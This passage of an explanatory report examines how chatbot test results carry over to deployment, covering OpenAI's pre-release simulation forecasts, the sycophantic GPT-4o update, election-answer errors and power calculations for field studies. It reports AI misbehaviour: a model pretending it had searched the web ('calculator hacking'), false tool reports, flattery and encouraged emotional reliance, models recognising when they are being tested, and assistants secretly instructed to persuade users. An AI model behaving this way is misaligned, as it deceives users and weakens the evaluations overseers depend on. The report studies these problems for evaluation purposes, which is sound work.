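| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
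| Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last row, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, is the worst error. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of whether the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes. If *K* of *N* real replies show a behaviour, a forecast rate *p* receives this penalty:

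Penalty = −(1/*N*) × [ *K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*) ]

The more surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct, the larger the penalty. The simulation had a lower penalty than a forecast using the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. A few common behaviours largely determine that average. For example, the forecast for untrue statements was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but it added more to the total penalty than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because untrue statements are much more frequent.

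The simulation did beat the no-change assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because those 11 could only be identified after release and assuming no change is bound to do badly on them. But someone deciding whether to release a model mostly wants warning of changes, which last year's rates can't provide. The simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple.

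The forecasts were less reliable when they predicted that an unwanted behaviour would become less common. Of the nine behaviours forecast to be more common in GPT-5.4 than they had actually been in GPT-5.2, eight were. Of the 11 forecast to be less common, only six were, and the other five included emotional reliance, which more than doubled. This difference could be partly luck, since it comes from one release and 20 behaviours, but a company would be wise to investigate any forecast rise and take only weak reassurance from a forecast fall.

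The results for earlier models were retrospective rather than true forecasts. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered its forecasts in March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April, when the model was already in use but the team had not yet looked at the outcomes. Registering the forecasts before looking protects against choosing them to fit the outcomes. However, a real release decision would have had to rely on the March version, which did not significantly beat either the difficult prompts or the no-change assumption.

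### What caused the errors

A forecast can go wrong because people start having different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own conversations. The model and the conversations now matched those in deployment, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the test environment. Comparing this replay with the original, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, showed how much the change in conversations mattered.

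Differences between the test environment and the product caused most of the largest errors. Had the two matched, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the test replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, the problem is easier to correct than one caused by unpredictable user behavior. The paper includes no later release that shows whether the fix worked.

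Conversations also change from week to week. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's hidden instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

Even with a perfect copy of the product, replays would still be limited because the new model writes only one reply, after a history that the old model helped create. If GPT-5.2 has spent an hour agreeing with someone's delusion, the replay shows whether GPT-5.4 would agree in the next reply, but not whether the delusion would have grown over an hour with GPT-5.4. Early attempts to simulate several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, perhaps because a simulated user has to write the person's messages.

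The same grader also measures both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all cases of emotional reliance, it does so both before and after release, so the forecast can look accurate while both figures are far too low. Agreement between them shows that the method predicts the grader's results, which is useful only to the extent that the grader is accurate.

The method will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The researchers calculated that their audit of about 700,000 conversations could reliably find new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred at least about three times in 100,000 replies, assuming the auditor never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more. Their only example of success is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1.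 They showed that an audit of a simulated release would have found it beforehand, but they did so in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Sessions in which agents run commands and edit files are harder to replay, because each step depends on how the computer responded to the last one. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the computer's responses, using about 120,000 records of its own employees' coding sessions. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to networks. Realistic sessions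 are necessary, but they don't by themselves make a forecast accurate.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with the public WildChat collection. They had each of three models regenerate the last reply in 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

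An outside auditor also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Estimates with errors that large are too inaccurate to predict how many people a failure will affect, but they could help a regulator or journalist choose which behaviours to ask a company about. WildChat came from people using ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that it predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

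### Tests that look like tests

Participants in a laboratory study know they are being watched, and models often have enough information to work out that they are too. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or a real conversation. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", their term for thoughts about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it.

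| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The detector labelled the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning showed metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations, probably because the simulations use real prompts. The detector seemed to identify traditional tests mainly from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write the answer to a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

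The figure of nearly 100% shows only that GPT-5.2 can tell a test from a conversation when asked. The much lower rates in the other two rows suggest that the model often wasn't considering whether it was being tested while it did the task, or at least that its reasoning didn't mention it. The tests in the first row also include a school mathematics competition, and it hardly matters whether a model knows that a competition problem is a test if it simply solves it.

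None of the three measures shows that awareness of being tested changed what the model did. Monitors that read the model's reasoning judged that awareness influenced its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. This is some evidence of an effect, but it depends on the reasoning being a faithful record of how the model decided. The tests also differ from ordinary conversations in much more than appearance, since their designers created them to provoke misbehaviour. To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers would have to give a model the same task with and without the signs that it is a test and compare its behaviour. The practical case for deployment simulation is that awareness has little opportunity to distort the result when a test looks like real use, so researchers have less need to settle this question.

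### The developer's model and the public's product

Even a test with perfectly representative prompts can mislead if it uses a different system from the one the public uses. In a study published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues compared seven systems through the developer API and the public chat window. All seven were less accurate in the chat window, by 1.9 to 4.6 points.

The average gap of 3.4 points can matter to somebody choosing between chatbots because some systems lost more than others. The seven systems' API ranking had an average correlation of only 0.52 with their ranking in the chat window. On one set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API but lost by 88.3% to 89.0% in the chat window. The two rankings matched closely only on a test where the systems' scores were far apart.

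The largest gap was on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with people whatever the facts. The researchers tested the model with posts about personal disputes, each in its original form and in a version that reversed who was in the wrong. Haiku sided with the writer in both versions 28.4 percentage points more often in the chat window than through the API. Someone who tested only through the API would have thought the chat product much more willing to disagree with people than it was.

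The chat product's hidden instructions explain part of the difference. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of those instructions to their API prompts, the answers became less consistent between attempts, much as they were in the chat window, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also switched off memory and, where they could, web search. Ordinary users generally leave these on, so the difference between the API results and the product as people use it could be larger or smaller than the study found.

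Other comparisons show that the chat window can be better or worse than the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found more sycophancy in the chat window for three of four models. But DeepSeek's rate of one kind, moral sycophancy, was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the chat window. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, a version of Grok scored about the same by both routes (74.8 and 71.7). Three months later, the API score was still 75 but the web score had fallen almost to zero, a change that testing only through the API would have missed.

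No fixed correction can therefore turn an API result into a prediction about the product. A result may not even predict later results obtained through the same route. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional users, also raises this problem.

Whether a test reflected how the released product behaves became a public dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services common voter questions taken from Google's search suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or out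 of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since the product has features that a developer's connection may lack. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai that directs people with questions about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. Claude.ai also adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation. But those instructions don't correct a wrong deadline, and people who don't click the banner are left with the wrong answer. If the web results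 really were comparable, the missing safeguards can't explain most of the errors.

When Anthropic asked two Claude models more than 600 questions about the midterms that spring, they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but the test measured whether the models searched, not whether their answers were right. The October test may also have used different Claude models. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, as Wang and colleagues did in their study, would show how much of the error rate is due to the product.

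### An update that users liked

Testing the real product with real users avoids all of these problems, but it can still give the wrong answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

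Automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, a live trial in which a small share of users received the update, and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release. They thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy.

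OpenAI gave the quantitative results more weight than the experts' unease and went ahead with the release, which was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The live trial probably missed the fault because it judged the model by the same kind of user ratings that had helped train it. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which OpenAI believes helped make the model more agreeable. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a test of approval, so the trial was a weak check on the effects of the training. Including more users would have made the trial more precise but no more likely to detect the fault.

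OpenAI's first statement also admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Flattery is pleasant in one reply, but its disadvantages, such as a bad decision made with too much confidence, may appear weeks later and never affect the ratings. The same bias appeared in the user ratings of Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. Live trials are good evidence of what users like in the first days, but they tend to miss anything users can't see or don't mind at the time.

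An expert's doubt about a model is a reason to find out, before release, what the tests aren't measuring. OpenAI's account doesn't show that such doubts should always overrule trials, because it covers one release in which they proved justified, and we don't know how many other updates felt slightly off to somebody and turned out fine. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the trial results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for interested users, which will help only if they are asked about more than whether they like the model.

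Deployment simulation might have caught the problem, because it can grade replies for faults that users enjoy. But OpenAI's 2026 list of 20 behaviours doesn't include sycophancy itself. The closest behaviours on the list are reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance. The simulation forecast a fall in encouraging emotional reliance, which then more than doubled.

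## Why results change, and how to estimate the change

OpenAI recognised the fault in its flattering update only after the full release. To find such faults before release, a company has to estimate how much a study's result will change in its own product. It can't apply one standard correction to every result, because persuasion shrank about tenfold in ordinary use, while a vaccine chatbot did better in the field than a different one had done in an online study. Researchers in other fields have been comparing controlled studies with ordinary conditions for much longer, and their results give an initial idea of how large the change can be.

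### Comparisons from older fields

In the 1940s, the psychologist Carl Hovland ran experiments on how media programmes affected soldiers' opinions, while the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld surveyed people about the media's role in elections and everyday decisions. They reached very different conclusions, as McDonald recounts in *Twentieth-Century Media Effects Research*. Lazarsfeld found that the media seldom converted anyone and mostly reinforced existing opinions. In 1959, Hovland tried to reconcile the two kinds of result. He pointed out that experimenters control who receives a message, whereas survey researchers study messages that reach people in their ordinary lives, where talking with friends and family can add to the effect.

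Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared survey experiments with real announcements on the same subjects. In one experiment, participants read a short text about when Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, would exhaust its reserves. Weeks later, the government issued a warning containing much the same facts. The second comparison was about a new citizenship test. The survey texts increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes, but the announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. They did affect people who had probably seen the news coverage, though less than the survey texts did and sometimes in the opposite direction. Low exposure therefore explained only part of the gap. The results for people who had probably seen the coverage are weaker evidence, because people chose whether to follow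 the news.

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) ran a cleaner test in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*. They randomly divided 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, between a laboratory and a field experiment. They offered the laboratory half $30 to visit a university, where some read four stories from the local newspaper before answering questions. They mailed a questionnaire to the field half after sending some households free Sunday papers containing the same stories. The stories had significantly larger effects in the laboratory. The gap seemed to narrow when the delay between the stories and the questions was more similar, so some of the effect in the field had probably faded before people answered. Both experiments used the same city, stories and week, but people willing to visit a campus may differ from those who return a questionnaire.

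The largest comparison concerns nudges, small changes to how an organisation presents a choice, such as simplifying a letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) found that in trials published in academic journals, nudges increased the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials that two American "nudge units" ran for government agencies, covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

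Most of this sixfold gap came from selective publication rather than from a difference between research and practice. DellaVigna and Linos applied the same selection rules to both groups, including that the trial took place in the field. They had every trial that the two units had run, but they estimated that academic trials without a significant result were ten times less likely to be written up and published. The academic trials were also small, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with 10,006 in the units' trials. A small trial usually reaches significance only if its estimate is large, and some estimates are large by luck.

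DellaVigna and Linos estimate that the academic average would have been 3.9 points without this selection. Selective publication therefore accounts for 4.8 of the 7.3 points between the two averages, or about two-thirds (they give a range of 60–70%). Differences in the kinds of nudge explain most of the rest. This split is uncertain because the margin of error around the 3.9-point estimate runs from about 0.2 to 7.6 points. Experience with such trials seems to help people forecast their results. The median nudge practitioner expected the units' trials to show an effect of 1.95 points, while the median academic expected 4.0.

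The first question about a published chatbot effect is whether it was ever as large as reported, and the second is why it would shrink in deployment. The British persuasion experiments collected almost 77,000 responses, so chance explains little of their results. A striking result from a single small study deserves more suspicion.

Baumel, Edan and Kane (2019), in *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement*, compared how much people used the same mental-health apps and websites inside and outside research. People work through these programmes without a therapist. In studies that recruited participants and assessed them before and after, the median rate of use was 4.06 times the rate among the general public. Three other papers measured use among ordinary users and found rates 0.84, 1.05 and 1.27 times the public rate. Because these are close to the public rate, they suggest that the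 fourfold difference comes from being in a trial and not from a faulty measure of public use.

One likely reason is that people who volunteer for a trial are more motivated to do what it asks, a concern that Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues (2021) raise in *e-Mental Health Program Usage Patterns in Randomized Controlled Trials*. Baumel and colleagues excluded studies that paid for use or had staff send reminders, so the gap could be wider for chatbot studies that pay people per conversation. However, the fourfold figure is the median of only 11 comparisons, which varied widely, and benefit may not rise in proportion to use.

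These results are a good reason to expect a smaller effect when people can ignore a message or drop a programme. They are less useful for predicting effects in services that people seek out for their own reasons. The ratios can't be multiplied together because they partly measure the same thing.

### Seven causes

| Cause | How it changes the result | Direction in deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
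| Exposure | Some people never meet the situation that the study created | Smaller average effect | Four in ten voters with the slanted assistant never saw it mention basic income |
| Paid attention | Participants read closely because that is their task | Usually smaller, but larger if a real problem makes people more attentive | Newspaper stories had larger effects in the laboratory than at home |
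| Strength of treatment | The product delivers a shorter or longer, weaker or stronger version | Usually smaller | The hidden arguments were about a quarter as long as the open ones |
| Who takes part | Volunteers differ from users in need, skill or motivation | Either | Only 12% of the Reddit users invited to discuss their conduct agreed |
| Self-report against conduct | Acting takes more effort than answering a question, but a willing person may need only a prompt | Either | The Chinese vaccine chatbot increased bookings without detectably changing attitudes |
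| Repetition over time | Novelty wears off, or small effects build up | Either | A warm chatbot's lead in engagement fell from 11 points to four in a month |
| Changes in the product | An update alters the replies, or how often people meet them | Either | New economics prompts helped raise the share of voters reached from a third to 60% |

Exposure depends heavily on the subject. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 4.5% of conversations concerned everyday money and work, and 0.04% concerned abortion. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week for eight weeks would average 3.6 conversations about money or work and 0.03 about abortion. At most about 3% of such users would give the chatbot a natural opening to argue about abortion in that time, however persuasive it was.

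A company can remove that limit by having the chatbot raise the subject unprompted. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball. A forecast of exposure to these claims based on April's logs would have been too low for May.

Attention is harder to measure because a person can have a message on screen without taking it in. The political scientist Donald Kinder, quoted by Barabas and Jerit, argues that experiments avoid the main obstacle to communication, "an inattentive audience, lost in the affairs of private life". Jerit and colleagues add that laboratory participants have made an appointment and consented, so they know they are in a study and probably concentrate more than usual.

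These causes overlap. A short remark is a weaker treatment and also gets less attention, so an analyst who lowers an estimate separately for each may count the same loss twice. The laboratory–field gap in Tallahassee already included the effects of exposure, attention and fading.

### The estimate as a formula

To carry a result over to a product, an analyst divides the users into groups and adds up what each group contributes:

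Effect in deployment = Σ over user groups of (share of users × exposure × effect on those exposed)

With a single group, this calculation reverses the division that gives a complier effect. In the headache example, where the six points apply to half of the users, multiplying six by one half gives three points.

The formula is simple arithmetic, but it gives the right answer only under these assumptions:

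1. The treatment does nothing to people who are not exposed to it.
2. Within each group, the people exposed in deployment respond as the study's participants from that group did. The study must therefore have included people from every group.
3. The treatment, the outcome and the setting are similar enough in the study and the product for the effect to be the same.
4. One person's exposure does not affect anybody else.
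5. The shares and the exposure stay as they were when the company measured them.

The second assumption depends on choosing groups that respond differently. Grouping people by how often they use a chatbot probably works better than grouping them by age or sex. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. People who used it on more days wrote more complex messages and did more complex and professional tasks, and these differences appeared early. A study of experienced users may therefore be a poor guide to occasional users, even if the occasional users gain experience later.

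Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat, the public collection used in several of the studies of refusals and simulated users, over-represents such heavy users and contains many requests that look automated. An outsider who uses WildChat to estimate shares or exposure for an ordinary consumer product could be badly wrong.

The third assumption failed in the eight-week persuasion experiment. A forecast based on the open conversation would have overestimated the effect of the hidden arguments and picked the wrong group as the easier one to persuade. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD. The hidden instruction to argue against each person's view led to at least one mention for 56% of supporters and 65% of opponents. Multiplying these figures gives forecasts of about 0.24 SD for supporters and 0.14 SD for opponents, but the actual effects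 were 0.022 SD and 0.057 SD.

Chance could explain the reversal, since both effects are tiny and the comparison wasn't planned in advance. But the treatments also differed, because the assistant often acknowledged the benefits of basic income before expressing doubts but usually argued for it directly. Dividing users into groups can't correct for a treatment that the study didn't test.

### A reminder to check sources

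In a hypothetical study, paid participants read a chatbot's answer to a question about medicines, and a random half also see a reminder to check the sources. In the group with the reminder, 32% open a source, compared with 20% in the other group, so the effect is 12 percentage points.

A company wants to put the reminder at the end of such answers in its product. According to its records, 30% of the people who ask these questions use a computer and 70% use a phone. Many stop reading early, so the reminder would appear on screen for 60% of the computer users and 20% of the phone users. For simplicity, each person asks one question.

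| Group | Share of users | Exposure | Effect on those exposed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 30% | 60% | 12 points | 2.16 points |
| Phone | 70% | 20% | 12 points | 1.68 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 32% | 12 points | 3.84 points |

The forecast is 3.8 percentage points, about a third of the study's result, even though the reminder works as well on everyone who sees it as it did in the study. Among a million users, about 38,000 more would open a source.

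Now suppose that all the study's participants used computers. On a phone, opening a source means leaving the app, so the reminder's effect on phone users who see it is only 3 points. Their contribution to the forecast falls from 1.68 points to 0.42, and the forecast falls to 2.6. A larger study of computer users would estimate the 12-point effect more precisely, but it would not reveal that the effect is smaller on phones.

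Other failures change the forecast by different amounts.

| What is different | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 points |
| Unpaid readers respond half as strongly | 1.9 points |
| Selective publication inflated the 12 points as much as it did the average academic nudge | 1.7 points |
| The reminder pushes the source links down the page, so people who don't reach it check 2 points less | 2.5 points |
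| The same, but they check 6 points less | −0.2 points |

The first assumption fails in the last two rows, where a modest side effect can outweigh the benefit because it affects the 68% of people who never see the reminder. An analyst who looked only at people who saw the reminder would report a success even though checking declined overall.

The study's uncertainty also carries over to the forecast. If its margin of error ran from 4 to 20 points, the forecast would run from 1.3 to 6.4 points before allowing for any of these failures. Working out a pessimistic and an optimistic case makes more sense than defending a single estimate of 3.8. If the reminder is worth adding even in the pessimistic case, the company doesn't need a better estimate.

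### When the formula breaks down

Adding up accurate estimates for individuals sometimes gives the wrong total, because advice given to one person can affect others. Suppose a study finds that urging people with headaches to ring a doctor gets more of them an appointment, and each participant rings a surgery with a free line. If a popular chatbot gives millions of people the same advice, some people will not get through, including some who have never used the chatbot. Effects on others can also be helpful, as when someone who catches an error warns a colleague. DellaVigna and Linos did not examine such effects, so their 1.4-point average for government nudges is not evidence that these effects are small.

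An average can hide rare, severe harms. If a chatbot lowered the well-being of one user in a thousand by 50 points on a 100-point scale and raised everyone else's by 0.1, the formula would give a gain of about 0.05 points. That average is correct, but it is useless for deciding whether the chatbot is safe. In practice, the analyst wouldn't know the 50-point figure, because few studies include enough people in crisis to estimate it. For such harms, a company needs a separate estimate of how many people could be hurt and how badly.

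Users may also adapt to the reminder. If its effect on those who see it were 12 points in the first month, 6 in the second and 3 in the third, the overall effect would average 2.2 points over the quarter instead of 3.8. The effect might also shrink because people learn to check without a reminder, which would be a good outcome.

The Copilot records suggest that people seldom change much without prompting. Over six months, the complexity of individual users' messages rose by 6–10%, and their habits otherwise changed little. The change across all users was about three times as large, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson studied what people asked and how they wrote, not how they responded to warnings, so their findings don't rule out people tiring of a reminder. But the shares in the formula can shift even if no individual changes. Simple factual look-ups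 fell from 62.4% of Copilot tasks to 49.2% between April and September 2024. A company that attached its reminder only to those look-ups and relied on exposure measured in April would, by the end of September, have overestimated the share of tasks carrying the reminder by about 27%.

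## How to check a finding in the field

The forecast for the reminder to check sources ranged from a gain of 3.8 percentage points to a small loss, depending on how unpaid readers respond and what happens to people who never scroll down to it. Narrowing that range requires studying people who are using the product for their own purposes. The main methods for doing this differ most in who has the access needed to use them.

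| Method | Who can run it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Research-run chatbot | Universities and other outsiders with funding | A rented model, a website, and participants who agree to use it |
| Random assignment in a live product | The company, or researchers working with it | Control over what each user sees, and records kept by user |
| Staged release | The company | Control over who gets the new version first |
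| Natural experiment in logs | Anyone who holds suitable logs | Stored replies and what users did next, but no control over the model |
| Donated conversations or browsing data | Outside researchers | People's permission, and an exported chat history or tracking software |

### What speaks for and against each method

Outside researchers who build their own chatbot can set its hidden instructions, keep every conversation and link each one to survey answers. Velez and colleagues did all of this in their eight-week persuasion experiment. They also gave people four weeks to get used to the assistant first, which a one-session study can't do. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during those weeks.

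The method is expensive, though. Payments could reach $56 per participant over the eight weeks, or about $177,000 for all 3,160, before the cost of the software, the models and the first month. Fewer than one in a thousand of the invited voters enrolled, and the researchers dropped another 1,227 people as too inactive before assigning anyone to a group. Doing this before assignment keeps the groups comparable, but the result applies only to people who will keep using an unfamiliar chatbot for pay. The participants were also more politically engaged than usual, since 61% had voted in the 2022 election, compared with 48% of all registered voters in the three states.

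Random assignment inside a live product avoids most of these problems, because people are already using the product for their own reasons. It is the best choice for a company testing the reminder. The company should assign whole accounts rather than single conversations, or the same person will see both versions. The main drawback for everyone else is that the company chooses what to measure and whether to publish. Its records also cover only what happens inside the product, so they won't show whether someone rang a doctor.

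In a staged release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If the company chooses the early users at random, the early stages are a randomised experiment at almost no extra cost, and the company can stop if something goes wrong. But the comparison group disappears once everyone has the new version, so measuring slow effects such as dependence requires keeping some users on the old version for longer. If the company starts with one country or with volunteers, it can only compare how much each group changed, which works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new version. Even an early stage can include many people in crisis. On a service with 500 million weekly users, 1% is five million people, and if 0.1% of them are in crisis, that is 5,000 people.

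Researchers can use logs to check a finding when nobody planned an experiment. Kireyev's study of refusals used the chance variation in a model's replies and needed no cooperation from the companies that made the models. This approach costs little and works on retired models, which a live trial cannot test. However, it measures the effect of the refusals a model happened to give, on the kinds of request it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. A live trial could estimate the effect of a new refusal policy across all consenting users.

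Some natural experiments depend on an event instead of chance, and these are usually weaker. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 users in the public WildChat collection. When GPT-4 became available alongside GPT-3.5, people who switched went back to experimenting with how they phrased requests. But users chose whether and when to switch, and those already inclined to experiment may have been more likely to do so. The researchers accept that their data can't establish cause.

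Donated data can show what one person does across different companies' products, so it is the natural way to find out whether someone refused by one chatbot asks another, or whether someone who ignores a cited source looks the answer up elsewhere. Donors are volunteers, and they can leave out embarrassing conversations. But an exported history records what people typed before they knew a researcher would read it, whereas people with tracking software installed know they are being recorded.

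### What to measure

A field study should measure what people do where it can. A study of the reminder should record whether people open a source and, if possible, whether they still act on a wrong answer. Ratings are a reasonable measure when the question is about opinions, as in the persuasion experiment.

One follow-up is often too few. In their earlier test of a chatbot that secretly favoured social media, Velez and colleagues asked the same five questions on seven occasions. The overall effect had almost gone after about nine weeks, but it faded at different rates across the questions. Eight weeks after the first measurement, people who had used the slanted version still agreed less strongly, by about 0.1 SD, that scientists consider social media harmful, while the effect on most other answers had become too small to detect. Asking only one question on one date could have suggested either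 that the effect lasted or that it had gone.

Researchers should also count exposure in every group, because a small effect could mean that the treatment is weak or that it rarely reached anyone. Before launch, Velez and colleagues tested their hidden instructions on 100 opening messages from participants' earlier conversations. The assistant raised basic income in 30% of conversations when told to argue for it and 23% when told to argue against it. In live use, it raised the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations. Participants had spent the earlier weeks on paid tasks, some of them about economic data, which may explain why the test overestimated exposure so much. Researchers also need the control group's count to tell how much exposure the treatment caused. Fewer than 1% of the control group had a conversation in which the unmodified assistant argued against their view of basic income,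 so nearly all the exposure in the other group came from the instruction.

### How many people it takes

The usual standard is 80% power with a two-sided 5% test. This means that the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and a 5% chance of reporting one, in either direction, when there is none. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *R*²) / *d*²

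Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. *R*² is the share of the variation in people's final answers that their earlier answers predict. If the researchers asked nothing beforehand, *R*² is zero and the formula reduces to about 15.7 / *d*².

| Effect to detect | No earlier answers | *R*² = 0.5 | *R*² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
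| 0.36 SD (one open conversation) | 120 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.068 SD (hidden arguments, people reached) | 3,400 | 1,700 | 680 |
| 0.034 SD (hidden arguments, everyone assigned) | 13,600 | 6,800 | 2,700 |

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. Low exposure also increases the sample needed. If a treatment reaches only half of the people assigned to it, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many participants, as the last two rows show.

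Earlier answers make an estimate more precise because people differ far more from one another than a chatbot changes them. Someone who strongly supported basic income in July will probably still support it in September, and a researcher who has the July answer can look only at the change. In the eight-week experiment, the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from one sample to another, was 0.018 SD. With 2,566 respondents and no adjustment, it would have been about 0.040 SD. Adjusting for six earlier measurements of the same attitude and a few other facts about each person therefore improved precision as much as recruiting nearly five times as many participants would have.

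Even so, the experiment was small for the effect it found. The smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.05 SD, or 2.8 times the standard error. If the true effect was 0.034 SD, a two-sided test had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. Velez and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, which can detect movement only in the direction argued. This raised the chance to about 60%.

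Studies must recruit extra people to allow for dropout. If 81% of participants answer the final survey, as in this experiment, a study needs to start with about 3,350 people per group to end with 2,700. At Velez and colleagues' recruitment rate, filling two groups of that size would take about 10.5 million emails, and they had usable addresses for only 12.1 million voters. An effect this small is therefore close to the limit of what an outside team can detect, although a large company could assign the same number of users in an afternoon.

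For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula uses the two percentages:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 20% of users would open a source without the reminder, detecting a rise of 3.8 percentage points takes about 1,900 people per group. Detecting a rise of 1.7 points, the pessimistic forecast, takes about 9,000 per group. The company should test enough people to detect the smallest gain that would make the reminder worth adding.

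These are numbers of people, not conversations. In one of Kireyev's groups, 29,936 conversations came from 10,130 users, some of whom returned many times. Treating each conversation as a separate person would have understated the standard error by a factor of 6.55 and made the estimate look far more precise than it was.

### How field evidence goes wrong

Public logs are the easiest field evidence to get, but the people in them can be very different from a product's users. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT's models through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, in return for their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In the table, light users were active on 1 to 10 days and heavy users on at least 26.

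| Subject (share of conversations) | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
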